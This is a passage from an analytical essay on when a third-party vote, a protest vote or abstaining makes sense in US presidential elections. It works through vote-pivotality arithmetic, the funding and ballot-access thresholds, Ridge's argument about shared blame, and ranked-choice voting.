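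Sarwark is right about the ambiguity, but it affects his own party too. A Libertarian vote might be a message about drugs, guns, foreign wars or simply the two major candidates, and a strategist who wants to win these voters back has to guess which or commission a poll to find out. Politicians know a good deal about public opinion before anyone votes, so they learn from a ballot only what polls haven't already shown them. Organising the protest doesn't seem to solve the problem. According to *A Taxonomy of Protest Voting*, the few protest votes that political elites have directed were either ineffectual or counterproductive.

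### Five percent of the national vote

Some consequences of a vote total are set by law. A party whose presidential candidate wins at least 5 percent but less than 25 percent of the national vote qualifies for federal money at the next presidential election. It receives a fraction of the grant available to a major party. That fraction is the party's vote divided by the average vote of the two major-party candidates. The full grant was about $123.5 million in 2024. At that rate, a party with exactly 5 percent of the 2024 vote, or 7.8 million votes, would have earned about $12.6 million.

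Every vote counts equally toward this threshold. A Green vote in Oklahoma helps the party reach 5 percent as much as one in Pennsylvania does, and the Oklahoma voter gives up much less influence over who becomes president. But a single vote earns the party the $12.6 million only if it would otherwise fall just short. By the same reasoning as for a tie, the chance of that is about f(5%)/n, without halving because the law has no coin toss at 5 percent. The table assumes 155 million voters and a forecast with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point.

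| Forecast for the party | Density at 5% | Chance that one vote reaches the threshold | Expected money for the party |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 39.9 | 1 in 3.9 million | $3.24 |
| 4% | 24.2 | 1 in 6.4 million | $1.96 |
| 3% | 5.4 | 1 in 29 million | $0.44 |
| 2% | 0.44 | 1 in 350 million | $0.04 |

For a party close to 5 percent, the chance that one vote takes it over the threshold is similar to a Pennsylvanian's chance of deciding the presidency in 2024. But much less is at stake, and a voter could help the party's finances as much by giving it a few dollars. Above the threshold, the grant rises by about $1.62 with each additional vote. Qualifying might also bring publicity and credibility, which are harder to value in dollars.

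No minor party has recently come close to the 5 percent of the national vote that would qualify it for federal campaign funding. Ross Perot won 8.4 percent in 1996, which entitled his Reform Party to $12.6 million for its next campaign. Ralph Nader explicitly aimed for 5 percent in 2000 but won 2.7 percent. The Libertarian Gary Johnson had about 9 percent in some polling averages in the summer of 2016 but finished with 3.3 percent, about 2.3 million votes short. Jo Jorgensen won 1.2 percent in 2020. In 2024, all the minor candidates combined received less than 2 percent.

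For a party polling at half a percent, a forecast based on a normal distribution gives a tiny chance of reaching 5 percent, but such forecasts are unreliable that far into the tail. Even under the generous assumption that the party has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finishing between 4.5 and 5.5 percent, the chance that one vote gets it to the threshold is about 1 in 1.6 billion, and the expected money from that vote is less than a cent. The 5 percent rule is a serious reason to vote for a minor party only when the party is polling at several percent late in the campaign.

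### Staying on the ballot

Many states let a party keep its place on the ballot if it wins a certain share of the vote, and a party that falls short has to collect signatures again. Suppose a party in a state with 2 million voters needs 2 percent and is forecast to get exactly that, with a standard deviation of half a percentage point. One vote then has about a 1 in 25,000 chance of keeping the party on the ballot. If a new petition would cost $100,000, the vote saves the party $4 on average.

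These chances are much better than the national ones because the electorate is smaller and a small party's vote is more predictable. But the benefit depends heavily on local rules. In Texas, a party can qualify for the ballot with 2 percent in any statewide race at any of the last five general elections. If it has already reached that share in a race for a minor office, another presidential vote does not help it qualify.

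In 2020 New York, a safe state, made it harder for parties to keep their ballot lines. A party now needs 2 percent of the vote or 130,000 votes, whichever is greater, at each election for president or governor. New Yorkers cast about 8.6 million votes in the presidential race that year, so a party needed roughly 172,000. The Libertarians got about 60,000 and the Greens about 33,000, so both lost their lines, and both fell too far short for a single vote to have had a realistic chance of changing that.

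New York lets more than one party nominate the same candidate and adds the votes together. The Working Families Party nominated Joe Biden and won 386,000 votes, easily enough to keep its ballot line. Those voters each supported Biden and helped a smaller party with a single vote. Most states do not allow this, so their voters have to choose one or the other.

### Rewards for loyal places

A party can also reward the places that vote for it, which gives people a reason to vote even when they know who will win. *Group Incentives and Rational Voting* (Smith, Bueno de Mesquita and LaGatta, 2016) uses the example of a politician who promises a park to whichever precinct gives her the most votes. She needs to see only the precinct totals, not how each person voted. A resident's vote may then decide whether the precinct gets the park, and Smith and colleagues call the chance of this the prize pivot.

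If two precincts are each expected to give a candidate λ votes, the prize pivot is about 1/(2√(πλ)). With 1,000 expected votes in each, that is 1 in 112. The formula assumes that residents decide independently, so it has the same weakness as the coin-toss model. If each precinct's expected total is uncertain by 5 percent, the chance falls only to about 1 in 210. With a million expected votes in each group, the same uncertainty lowers it from 1 in 3,500 to 1 in 177,000. Rewards of this kind are therefore a much better reason to vote when city wards compete for them than when states do.

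The contest works well only between two groups. With three, the smallest has little hope of beating both others, so its members have less reason to vote and it falls further behind. A threat to punish the least supportive group avoids this problem because the group in most danger has the strongest reason to turn out. A politician with many groups to motivate may therefore prefer threats to prizes.

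Smith and colleagues give several real examples. In Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago, ward representatives get votes on Democratic Party committees in proportion to the number of Democratic votes cast in their wards. Both national parties give extra convention delegates to states that supported them in the past. Singapore's People's Action Party is notorious for cutting housing and services in neighbourhoods that vote against it. Smith and colleagues also cite a newspaper's complaint that New York's mayor left the Upper East Side unploughed after a 2014 snowstorm, but this is weaker evidence because snowploughs miss streets for many reasons.

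For a voter in a safe state, the most relevant reward is extra convention delegates, and a few more among thousands is a modest gain. Elsewhere, the reward may be worth more to the voter than her chance of affecting the election. But it rarely benefits the public as a whole, because building a park in one precinct usually means that another goes without.

### Voting as expression

Harper also teased libertarians who refuse to vote because one ballot changes nothing. To be consistent, he said, they should also stop applauding at performances and cheering at games. Henderson thought this was the better argument and expected Harper to conclude that voting is a means of expression.

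The economist Geoffrey Brennan and the philosopher Loren Lomasky developed that idea in *Democracy and Decision* (1993). They argue that because one vote has so little effect on the outcome, people vote mainly to express support, as fans do when they cheer. The value of expressing support comes from voting itself, so it doesn't depend on p and is the same in Oklahoma as in Pennsylvania.

Voting to express support differs from voting out of duty, which Riker and Ordeshook included in D. A citizen can satisfy a sense of duty by voting for anyone, but she can express support for the Greens only by voting Green. Expressive value can therefore affect whom she votes for as well as whether she votes.

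It can also lead her to vote for something she would reject if the decision were hers alone. Suppose a candidate would raise a Pennsylvanian's taxes by $1,000 to help the poor. With a 1 in 3.4 million chance of deciding the election, voting for him costs her an expected 0.03 cents. If feeling generous is worth a cent to her, she will vote for him, though she might never give $1,000 herself. People can also express spite at the same low expected cost. Under Brennan and Lomasky's theory, a voter who cares about the outcome therefore has a reason to check whether she would appoint her favourite candidate if the choice were hers alone.

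Expressing a view is the only effect of a ballot in a safe state that doesn't depend on other people's votes. Its value depends on how much it matters to the voter, who could also express herself by putting up a sign or arguing with her friends. If voting costs her $30, the satisfaction has to be worth at least $30 to justify the trip by itself. She could test this by asking whether she would still go if she knew that officials would lose her ballot before the count.

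## When a third-party vote is the better choice

A voter who prefers one major candidate to the other but votes for a third party gives up her small chance of deciding which of them wins. Whether that is a good choice depends on whether her state is safe or swing, how much the outcome matters and what else she can achieve with her vote.

### The break-even rule

Suppose a voter likes Clark, a minor candidate, best of all, and prefers Adams to Baker. If she votes for Adams instead of Clark, she raises Adams's chance of winning by p, which is worth pB. A vote for Clark has other value, s<sub>C</sub>, such as a signal to the major parties. A vote for Adams has some too, s<sub>A</sub>, because it adds to his mandate. She should vote for Clark if

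s<sub>C</sub> − s<sub>A</sub> > pB

The effort of voting doesn't affect which candidate a voter should choose, because she makes the same trip whichever name she marks. Hoffman wrote in *Vote-trading and personal honor*, during the 2016 campaign, that "A protest vote has the same value anywhere", but that what a voter gave up by not voting for Clinton differed greatly between swing states and safe ones.

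The table uses public stakes of $165 billion, or $500 per American. The second row is Neyman's estimate for a typical swing state, from *The value of a vote in the 2024 presidential election*. The last column shows how much a million third-party votes would have to achieve, as a share of the difference between the two possible presidencies, for each vote to be worth casting.

| Voter's state | p | Break-even value of a third-party vote | What a million such votes must achieve |
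|---|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania, 2024 | 1 in 3.4 million | $48,500 | 29% |
| Typical swing state, 2024 | 1 in 6 million | $27,500 | 17% |
| Average voter's, 2024 | 1 in 28 million | $5,900 | 3.6% |
| Safe state | 1 in 1 billion | $165 | 0.1% |
| Very safe state | 1 in 100 billion | $1.65 | 0.001% |

The percentages are a million times p, so they don't depend on the guess of $500. In Pennsylvania, a million Libertarian or Green votes would have to change policy by nearly a third as much as changing the president does. It is hard to think of a recent American protest vote that achieved anything like that. In a state where p is 1 in a billion, a million such votes would need only a 1 percent chance of causing a change a tenth as important as the choice of president.

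The dollar figures are benefits to the public, so a voter can't compare them directly with her own pleasure in voting for Clark. If she values a stranger's dollar at one cent of her own, that pleasure has to be worth $485 to her in Pennsylvania to outweigh the public benefit, and $1.65 in the state where p is 1 in a billion. In a safe state, she therefore has good reason to vote purely to express herself, even if she cares a little about everyone else.

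She should also allow for doubt about which major candidate is better. If she thinks Adams is better but has only a 55 percent chance of being right, the break-even value in Pennsylvania falls from $48,500 to $4,850. If she has no idea, it falls to zero, and even a weak reason to vote for Clark is enough. Disliking both major candidates doesn't lower the break-even value.

A swing-state voter can also pursue her two aims separately, by voting for one party and donating to the other. Neyman guessed that $1,000 in donations would gain Harris one more swing-state vote, so a Pennsylvanian who voted Green would have had to donate about that much to make up for the vote Harris lost. If she voted for Harris, she could have made up for the lost Green vote with far less money, because even a party right at the 5 percent threshold for federal funding gains only about $3 in expected funding from each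 vote. A donation doesn't show up in the vote totals, but the party can spend it on finding other voters.

### Why "safe" does not settle the matter

In *Go Ahead, Throw Your Vote Away* (2016), the economist Thomas Hazlett looked forward to voting Libertarian in South Carolina because there was "no opportunity cost". A friend replied that the opportunity cost was Trump getting elected. Hazlett answered with FiveThirtyEight's estimates of the chance that each state would give the winner the deciding electoral votes: 17.9 percent for Florida, 11.5 percent each for Ohio and Pennsylvania, and less than 2 percent for any state outside a group of twelve. He multiplied by the chance that one vote would decide the state and got 0.0. He concluded that the two thirds of Americans who lived outside the swing states could vote for a third party without guilt.

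The Libertarian voter in South Carolina rounded his chance of deciding the election to zero before multiplying it by the stakes. If that chance was 1 in a billion, his vote cost the public an expected $165. He would have been justified if he thought the vote achieved more than that, but he needed to compare the two.

Even a small chance of deciding the election can be worth a lot when the stakes are large. An essay on the London School of Economics' blog, LSE (2020), assumes that the better candidate would raise national income by 1 percent, or $900 billion. A vote with a 1 in 9 million chance of being decisive is then worth $100,000, and a Californian's vote, with a 1 in 600 million chance, is worth $1,500. A calculation in Aaronson's *The $10 billion voter* puts the difference between the candidates of 2000 at $6 trillion, mostly because of the Iraq war and the financial crisis. With that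 difference, even a 1 in a billion chance is worth $6,000. But nobody could have known the figure in November 2000, and the calculation attributes the whole financial crisis to the president, although it had many causes.

A weak signal is unlikely to be worth $1,500, let alone $6,000. But if presidents make that much difference, persuading one to change a major policy is also worth more. The choice depends on the ratio between these two values, so the percentages in the table are a better guide than the dollar amounts.

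A vote for a major candidate can also matter in a safe state through the national popular vote. In The Monkey Cage in 2016, Andrew Gelman advised people to vote for president even in New York or Kansas, because the popular vote could be close and winning it gives a president some legitimacy. He thought this could matter in a year when some Republican senators were saying they would not consider any of Clinton's Supreme Court nominees. On his own blog, Gelman (2016) put the chance of one vote deciding the popular-vote winner at around 1 in 10 million.

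If winning the popular vote, without changing who becomes president, is worth a thousandth as much as winning the presidency, or $165 million, then one vote's chance of deciding it is worth $16.50. If it is worth a hundredth as much, the chance is worth $165, the same as a 1 in a billion chance of deciding the presidency. In the safest states, this chance is probably the main thing a third-party voter gives up. It is the same in every state, so it is no smaller in Oklahoma than in a swing state.

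The signal may be slightly stronger in swing states, although Hoffman assumed it was the same everywhere, because a major party has more reason to court third-party voters in a state it might lose. In *The Libertarian Party, the Mises Caucus and Donald Trump*, Friedman quotes Angela McArdle, who chaired the Libertarian Party in 2024, as saying that Trump had promised to put a Libertarian in his cabinet. A candidate makes such promises because he thinks libertarian votes could matter somewhere. But the break-even value is about 290 times as high in Pennsylvania as in a state where p is 1 in a billion. The signal would have to be about 290 times as strong in Pennsylvania to cancel that difference, and nothing suggests that it is.

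As evidence that minor parties influence policy, Hazlett cites the Socialist Party, which won about 880,000 votes in 1932, barely 2 percent. Within a few years Social Security, a minimum wage and large public works, all Socialist proposals, had become law. But Franklin Roosevelt's Democrats would have had strong reasons to adopt those policies even if no one had voted Socialist, because a quarter of the workforce was unemployed in 1932 and they had just won a landslide.

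*Don't throw away your vote on a major party* makes a different case for protest votes in safe states. In 2016, another 100,000 minor-party votes in California would hardly have changed Clinton's or Trump's total, but they would have raised Gary Johnson's total there by 60 percent from the previous election, or more than doubled Jill Stein's. Supporters who had stayed away because they felt alone might then have joined in. This is a good reason to consider a third-party vote more visible than a major-party one. However, each of the 100,000 voters contributes only a hundred-thousandth of the effect, and a minor party's very small share would still be very small after doubling.

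### Splitting the advice by state

Several people have turned this reasoning into public advice. In a 2024 article, Walter Block urged Libertarians to back Trump only in swing states. The blogger Scott Alexander gave similar advice to a more left-leaning readership. His 2016 endorsement named "Clinton, Johnson, Or Stein", and in 2024, on the *Astral Codex Ten Podcast*, he recommended Harris in swing states and "Harris or your third-party candidate of choice" in safe ones. He also pointed readers to a site for swapping votes between states.

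Alexander permits a third-party vote in a safe state but doesn't recommend it. The break-even rule supports that caution, because where p, the chance that one vote decides the election, is 1 in a billion, the better choice depends on how much the voter thinks a protest vote achieves. That judgment hardly affects the choice in Pennsylvania, a swing state.

In *Make safe states matter*, Rob Richie (2024), a co-founder of the electoral reform group FairVote, tells safe-state voters that they are free to vote exactly as they want and should use that freedom if they seek dramatic change. He counts 36 states that one candidate won by at least 10 points in 2020, and considers their results certain even if millions of their voters abandon the major parties. He also suggests that minor candidates would win more votes by withdrawing from the swing states, as Robert F. Kennedy Jr. had just tried to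 do, because voters elsewhere would no longer worry about spoiling the election.

A 10-point lead is a loose threshold for calling a state safe. In the earlier invented forecast comparing a swing state with a safe one, the safe state had an expected split of 58 to 42, a 16-point lead, and p was 1 in 4 billion. With an expected split of 55 to 45, p rises to about 1 in 42 million.

| Expected lead in the state | p | Break-even value of a third-party vote |
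|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 1 in 2.4 million | $69,000 |
| 10 points | 1 in 42 million | $3,900 |
| 16 points | 1 in 4 billion | $41 |

A voter at the edge of Richie's list therefore gives up about 95 times as much as one in a state with a 16-point lead. Margins from the last election can also be out of date. New Jersey was on his list because Biden had won it by 16 points, but Harris won it by only 6. Virginia and New Mexico, which had barely qualified at a little over 10 points, also fell to about 6. All three stayed Democratic, and a Republican who carried them would hardly have needed their electors to win, so Richie's advice did no harm. But a voter who wants to rely on it should check this year's polls first.

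### The Greens in 2004

After many Democrats blamed Nader for Bush's victory in 2000, the Green Party had to decide whether to confine its 2004 campaign to safe states. About 230 Greens met in Washington in July 2003 to discuss the election. According to Glick, in *The Green Party in 2004*, a clear majority in a non-binding straw poll preferred an "all-out" campaign.

A year later, the party nominated David Cobb, a lawyer who had managed Nader's Texas campaign in 2000 and had proposed something close to a safe-state campaign. The Los Angeles Times' *Green Candidate Isn't Yielding to Nader* (2004) describes his plan to concentrate on the roughly 40 states outside the battlegrounds. In the battlegrounds, he would urge progressives to vote their consciences, whether for the Democrat, John Kerry, or for someone further left.

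Supporters and critics both took this as a coded endorsement. The Nation's *Nader, Cobb and the Greens* described it approvingly as advice to "essentially vote for Kerry" in about ten states. A new group, Greens for Kerry, made the same request openly and hoped to collect 10,000 pledges in the battlegrounds. One of its arguments was that helping Bush win again would hurt the Green Party, so a swing-state vote for the Greens might do the party more harm than good. Cobb told North Coast Journal (2004) that with growing influence came "the responsibility to exercise the power wisely and intelligently".

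The nomination probably affected the election more than Cobb's advice did, because a few hundred convention delegates could keep Nader off millions of ballots. Nader was running as an independent and wanted the Greens' endorsement, which could have given him their place on state ballots. Without it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Close Vote Costs Nader the Green Nomination*, he had to qualify on his own in battlegrounds including Wisconsin, Oregon, Minnesota, New Mexico and Nevada, and many experts expected him to fail in some of them.

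Cobb argued that his approach would build the party. He won about 120,000 votes, or 0.1% of the national total, while Nader won about 465,000. These results are weak evidence against the strategy, because Cobb was almost unknown and had raised less than $40,000 by late June, when Nader had raised nearly $1 million. Carol Miller, co-chair of the New Mexico Greens, had doubted from the start that the strategy would build anything. New Mexico was a battleground state, so the party there would have had to hold back in every presidential election.

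### The Libertarians' reverse strategy

Libertarian leaders used the same division of states for a different purpose in 2024. McArdle wanted to promote the party's nominee, Chase Oliver, in Democratic states to take protest votes from Biden. She said the aim was to stop Biden, and she left Libertarians in Republican states to do as they liked.

McArdle's plan could have reduced Biden's national total, but it could have helped Trump win the presidency only in states close enough for Oliver's votes to matter. Even there, it would have worked only if Oliver drew more votes from Biden than from Trump. Block feared that Oliver would draw more from Trump, and evidence from earlier Libertarian campaigns supports his view more than hers.

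The economist David Friedman thinks the Libertarian Party should help neither side and should use elections to spread its ideas. His advice suits a party better than it suits a swing-state voter. A campaign can reach millions of people with a speech, but a Pennsylvanian who votes Libertarian does very little to spread the party's ideas and gives up the full value of pB.

### Refusing the lesser evil

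Others reject giving voters different advice in safe and swing states. Kevin Zeese, Nader's spokesman, called the safe-state strategy "a recipe for disaster" for any third party that would "kowtow to the Democratic Party". A letter writer in The Badger Herald, a Wisconsin student newspaper, judged candidates by whether they refused "the ill logic of lesser evilism". The writer was not satisfied when Cobb's campaign denied having a safe-state strategy, because its call to vote for Cobb in Montana included a reminder that Montana wasn't a swing state. Marxists Internet Archive's *Green Party Convention* complained that Cobb had put defeating Bush ahead of building the party.

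These critics think that a party which stands aside whenever its votes might matter gives the major parties no reason to change. If the Democrats know that Greens will always support them in Wisconsin, they can ignore Greens there. This is a serious argument about parties, but for one voter it only raises s, and it would have to raise s to tens of thousands of dollars. She may also object on principle to supporting a candidate she thinks is evil, whatever the consequences. The break-even rule can't refute that objection, but she can use it to estimate how much other people are likely to lose if she acts on her principle, which is a great deal in Pennsylvania and almost nothing in Wyoming.

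### Ridge on throwing a vote away

In *Voting for Less than the Best*, the philosopher Michael Ridge (2021) looks for a moral reason, independent of the chance of deciding the election, not to vote for hopeless candidates. He begins with a dilemma from Paul Meehl. If a vote is pointless because it almost certainly won't change the result, nobody should bother to vote. If there is some other reason to vote, it seems to favour the candidate the voter thinks best, however unlikely that candidate is to win.

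Ridge finds that most of the usual reasons for voting favour voting for the best candidate. If people should follow whichever rule would have the best results when everyone follows it, "vote for the best" looks like a good rule. If voting expresses support, backing a worse candidate is like cheering for a team you want to lose. And if voting strengthens the winner's moral authority, as the philosopher Alexander Guerrero argues, it is odd to strengthen the authority of someone who doesn't deserve it.

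He also considers a Kantian argument against the maxim "I will vote for my favourite unless she has no realistic chance." If everyone adopted it, nobody could know who had a realistic chance, because everyone would be waiting for everyone else to decide. In practice, voters can start from polls and past results. But polls can also keep a candidate from winning even when most voters like her best, if they all believe that the others won't support her.

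Ridge doubts that expected value can solve Meehl's problem, partly because people may ignore such tiny chances and partly because voting responsibly takes a lot of work. The second objection is much weaker when a voter who has already done that work is choosing between candidates, since she has done it whether she votes for Adams or Clark.

His own solution builds on work by the philosophers Alvin Goldman and Carolina Sartorio. Goldman argued that each vote for a winner helps cause the victory, even if the winner would have won without it, much as each member of a firing squad helps cause a death. Sartorio objected that a part of a cause need not itself be a cause. On her amended view, voters share responsibility for what they cause together. That gives people a reason to vote, since they can earn some credit if the better candidate wins and avoid some blame if the worse one does.

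Ridge applies this to an election between Horrible, Acceptable and Great. Everyone votes, and the result is:

| Candidate | Votes |
|---|---|
| Horrible | 10 million |
| Acceptable | 9 million |
| Great | 2 million |

Horrible would have lost if all of Great's supporters had voted for Acceptable, or if all of Acceptable's supporters had voted for Great. At first sight, then, the two groups are equally to blame for Horrible's win.

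Ridge answers that each group's blame is divided among its members. Each of Great's 2 million voters bears one 2-millionth of the blame for that group's failure to stop Horrible, while each of Acceptable's 9 million voters bears only one 9-millionth. He says this makes Great's voters eight or nine times as culpable, but the figure is 4.5 on this way of dividing the blame, which he prefers. It is 8 if the blame is divided by the number who needed to switch, about 1 million of Great's voters and 8 million of Acceptable's.

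The argument depends mainly on the assumption that blame can be divided. Ridge admits that this conflicts with common sense in the case of a firing squad, whose members are all fully guilty of murder. If their blame were divided, people planning a crime could reduce their punishment by recruiting more accomplices. He finds the assumption more plausible for negligence, where nobody sets out to do wrong, and for credit, as when a big donor to a good cause deserves more praise than someone who gives pennies. Most people who vote badly do so by mistake, so he thinks blame for voting badly can be divided too.

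Even if it can, the difference becomes small when some people don't vote. Ridge adds 14 million abstainers to his example. Not counting Horrible's voters, 16 million people then failed to support Acceptable and 23 million failed to support Great. A Great voter bears one 16-millionth of the blame for the first failure, and an Acceptable voter bears one 23-millionth for the second, so the Great voter is only about 1.4 times as culpable. A difference that small is a weak reason to tell someone not to throw her vote away. Abstainers bear both shares, which fits the common view that staying at home is worse than a protest vote.

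Dividing the blame also produces an odd jump in each supporter's share. In the version without abstainers, if Great had won only 900,000 votes, her supporters couldn't have saved Acceptable, who was a million votes behind, so they would bear no blame. If she had won 1.1 million, each supporter would bear about one 1.1-millionth of the blame. A voter can't tell beforehand which situation she will be in, and her ballot has the same effect in both. Ridge suggests that voters minimise their expected blame, but that requires the probabilities he had hoped to avoid.

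He adds that voting for Great is easier to justify when Horrible is unlikely to win. This condition needs adjusting for a presidential election. In 2016, Trump's chance of becoming president was the same for a Green in California as for a Green in Michigan, but Michigan's Greens could together have moved their state's electors to Clinton, while she was already winning California's. If responsibility depends on what a group could have changed, Ridge's theory supports the same split between safe and swing states as the break-even rule, without estimating the value of a presidency.

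### What spoiler elections show

Under Ridge's theory, it matters whether third-party voters could have changed an election. They could have in Florida in 2000, where, as Aaronson points out, Gore needed fewer than 1 percent of Nader's nearly 100,000 voters to win. Herron and Lewis's ballot study found that Gore would have won the state if Nader had not run, although about 40 percent of Nader's voters would have preferred Bush.

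Ridge notes that in 2016 Stein's votes exceeded Trump's lead over Clinton in Pennsylvania, Michigan and Wisconsin, and that Clinton would have won if 70 percent of all Johnson and Stein voters had chosen her. But a reader of David Henderson's 2020 post on Econlib quoted an exit poll in which only 25 percent of third-party voters said they would otherwise have chosen Clinton, while 15 percent would have chosen Trump and 55 percent would not have voted. On those figures, Clinton would have gained a net 10 votes from every 100 third-party voters.

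| State, 2016 | Votes for Johnson and Stein | Clinton's net gain | Trump's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 223,599 | 22,360 | 10,704 |
| Pennsylvania | 196,656 | 19,666 | 44,292 |
| Wisconsin | 137,746 | 13,775 | 22,748 |

By the poll's figures, Clinton would have won Michigan in a two-way race, but in Pennsylvania she would have needed a net gain of 23 votes from every 100 Johnson and Stein voters, more than twice what the poll implies. She would still have lost the presidency, which agrees with Devine and Kopko's conclusion that the two candidates didn't cost her an Electoral College majority. The poll is national, though, and people in close states may have answered differently. Henderson's correction of Block on the 2020 election uses the same kind of arithmetic.

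In 2024, third-party voters could not have changed the winner even if they had all voted for Harris. Trump led by about 120,000 votes in Pennsylvania, where Stein and Oliver together won about 68,000. His lead in Georgia, North Carolina, Arizona and Nevada was also larger than the combined vote for all minor candidates. Their voters could have given Harris at most Michigan and Wisconsin, which would have left her with 251 of the 270 electoral votes she needed.

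These findings are useful for judging a candidate who decides to run, but they matter less to a voter, who chooses only her own ballot.

### Whether voters already follow the rule

If third-party supporters consider how likely their vote is to decide the election, minor candidates should do worse in close states. Hazlett believes this happens and that the public understands the reasoning, but he gives no figures. The 2024 results fit his claim at first sight, since all candidates other than Trump and Harris together won about 1.3 percent of the vote in the seven battleground states and about 2 percent elsewhere.

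Much of this gap arose instead because Kennedy got his name removed from most swing-state ballots, so voters there often couldn't choose him. Without his votes, the shares are about 1.2 percent in the battlegrounds and 1.4 percent elsewhere. New York lowers the second figure because its ballot listed no minor candidates for president.

Nader's results in 2000 show how much a state's politics can obscure the effect.

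| State, 2000 | Lead of the state's winner | Nader's share |
|---|---|---|
| Florida | 0.01 points | 1.6% |
| Wisconsin | 0.2 points | 3.6% |
| Oregon | 0.4 points | 5.0% |
| Minnesota | 2.4 points | 5.2% |
| Texas | 21 points | 2.2% |
| Massachusetts | 27 points | 6.4% |

Nader did better in Massachusetts than in Florida, as Hazlett would predict, but he also did more than twice as well in Oregon as in Texas. He appealed to liberals, and Oregon had more of them than Texas. A fair test would compare people with similar opinions in close and safe states, or follow the same state as it became more competitive. Still, if most of his supporters had based their choice on how close the race was, he could hardly have won 5 percent in Oregon, which Gore carried by less than half a point. Many of them must have thought that s was very large or that B was close to zero, or have given no thought to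 p.

### What ranked ballots change

Voters face this choice because a ballot normally lets them vote for only one candidate. Under ranked-choice voting, also called instant-runoff voting, a voter ranks the candidates. Officials eliminate the candidate with the fewest first choices, transfer each of that candidate's ballots to the voter's next choice, and repeat until one candidate wins. Maine and Alaska used the system for president in 2024.

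A voter who ranks Clark first and Adams second can then support Clark and still help Adams against Baker. As long as Clark is sure to be eliminated early, she gives up almost none of pB by ranking him first, so even a small s is reason enough to do so. A Green voter in a swing state could support her own party as freely as one in Vermont.

Ordinary runoffs solve only part of the problem. In Georgia's 2020 Senate race, the Republican David Perdue finished first with 49.7 percent, just short of the majority he needed, and a Libertarian won 2.3 percent. A reader of Henderson's post pointed out at the time that those Libertarian votes might have forced the runoff. Perdue lost it in January 2021, and the Democrats won control of the Senate. The runoff gave Libertarians who preferred Perdue a second chance to support him, but their first-round votes could still hurt him by keeping him below a majority,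 and everyone had to vote again.

A ranked ballot can still backfire when the third party is strong enough to overtake a major one. Suppose 100 people have voted, giving Baker 40 first choices and Adams and Clark 30 each. All of Clark's voters rank Adams second. Of Adams's voters, 16 rank Baker second and 14 rank Clark second. One more voter, who prefers Clark to Adams and Adams to Baker, has yet to vote. A coin toss settles any tie for last place.

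| The last voter | Eliminated first | Final count | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks Clark first, Adams second | Adams | Baker 56, Clark 45 | Baker |
| Ranks Adams first | Clark | Adams 61, Baker 40 | Adams |
| Abstains | Adams or Clark, by coin toss | Baker 56–44, or Adams 60–40 | Baker or Adams |

In an instant-runoff election, a voter who ranks her favourite first can elect the candidate she likes least, in which case she would have done better to stay at home. Samuel Baltz (2023), in *The probability of casting a pivotal vote in an Instant Runoff Voting election*, calls this kind of effect "indirect pivotality", because ranking one candidate causes a different one to win. It requires a near-tie for elimination, so it is not a concern for supporters of a party with 2 percent of the vote, but it becomes one if the party succeeds.

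Baltz also calculated the chance that one ballot would change the winner under each system. In simulated elections with 1,000 voters and three to five candidates, it was about the same with ranked ballots as without them. The simulations treat comparisons between the candidates' totals as independent, which they aren't in real elections, so the exact chances wouldn't apply to a state election. But the simulations give no reason to expect that ranked ballots would make a vote in Oklahoma more likely to change the winner.

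Richie wants more states to adopt ranked-choice voting and to join the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact. Third-party voters in safe states have particular reason to want both reforms together. If the compact took effect without ranked ballots, every voter would have roughly a 1 in 19 million chance of deciding the election, based on the summer 2024 forecast, and every third-party vote would give up about $8,700 in expected value. A protest vote in Pennsylvania would give up less than it does now, but safe-state voters would lose the freedom Richie urges them to use, which is to vote third-party with little effect on who wins.

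## When abstaining is the better choice

Unlike a switch from Adams to Clark, staying at home saves the cost of voting. In recent work such as Meir and Ghalme's *On Condorcet's Jury Theorem with Abstention* (2025), the standard rule for this choice is still Riker and Ordeshook's. Turned round, it tells a voter to stay at home rather than vote for Adams if

pB + s<sub>A</sub> < c

or, equivalently, if p is below (c − s<sub>A</sub>)/B. Suppose the trip costs her $30, a vote for Adams has $5 of other value to her, and the better president is worth $500 to each of 330 million Americans.

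| How much she cares about others | B, as she values it | She should stay at home if p is below |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | $500 | 1 in 20 |
| A stranger's dollar is worth 10 cents to her | $16.5 billion | 1 in 660 million |
| Everyone counts equally | $165 billion | 1 in 6.6 billion |

The selfish voter should never vote to influence the outcome. The second voter should vote in any swing state, or if her chance of deciding the election (p) is the average American's, 1 in 28 million, but not if it is 1 in a billion. If she is unsure which candidate is better, the expected benefit (B) is smaller, so she needs a higher p to justify voting.

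Clark can't win, so p doesn't matter when she compares voting for him with staying at home. She should stay at home if s<sub>C</sub>, the other value of a vote for Clark, is less than c. The next table compares all three options for the voter in the middle row, with s<sub>C</sub> at $25.

| Option | Pennsylvania, 1 in 3.4 million | Safe state, 1 in 1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Vote for Adams | $4,858 | $21.50 |
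| Vote for Clark | $25 | $25 |
| Stay at home and save the trip | $30 | $30 |

In both states, staying at home is better than voting for Clark, but in Pennsylvania voting for Adams is far better than either. In the safe state the voter should stay at home, at least if the presidency is the only thing on the ballot.

### Local contests and blank lines

The presidency is almost never the only contest on the ballot, and a voter makes one trip for all of them. A safe state can have close local races with small electorates. In a typical contested race for a state legislative district with 20,000 voters, the chance that one vote decides the outcome is about 1 in 20,000, roughly in line with Mulligan and Hunter's count of real state elections.

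If the district has about 43,000 residents and the better candidate is worth $50 to each of them, the stakes are $2.15 million. The table shows what one vote is worth at those stakes.

| Race in the district | p | Value to the public | Value to a voter who counts others' dollars at 10 cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even, forecast off by about 5 points | 1 in 5,000 | $430 | $43 |
| Typical contested race | 1 in 20,000 | $108 | $10.80 |
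| One side expected to get 65% | 1 in 450,000 | $4.80 | $0.48 |
| Only one candidate | 0 | $0 | $0 |

An even race is enough to justify the voter's $30 trip. A typical race isn't, and neither is the $25 she gets from voting for Clark, but together they are worth $35.80, so she should go.

The $50 is a guess, and it could be much too low if the seat might decide which party controls the chamber, as one seat did in Virginia in 2017. Suppose control is worth $100 to each of 8 million people in a state, and this district has a 1 in 100 chance of deciding it. That adds $8 million to the stakes, nearly four times the original figure.

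Each contest takes its own time to study. If our voter needs an hour to learn about the legislative candidates, and values that hour at $30, the whole outing costs $60 and she should stay at home. If she goes anyway, for Clark or for a school board race she already follows, she can skip the legislative race.

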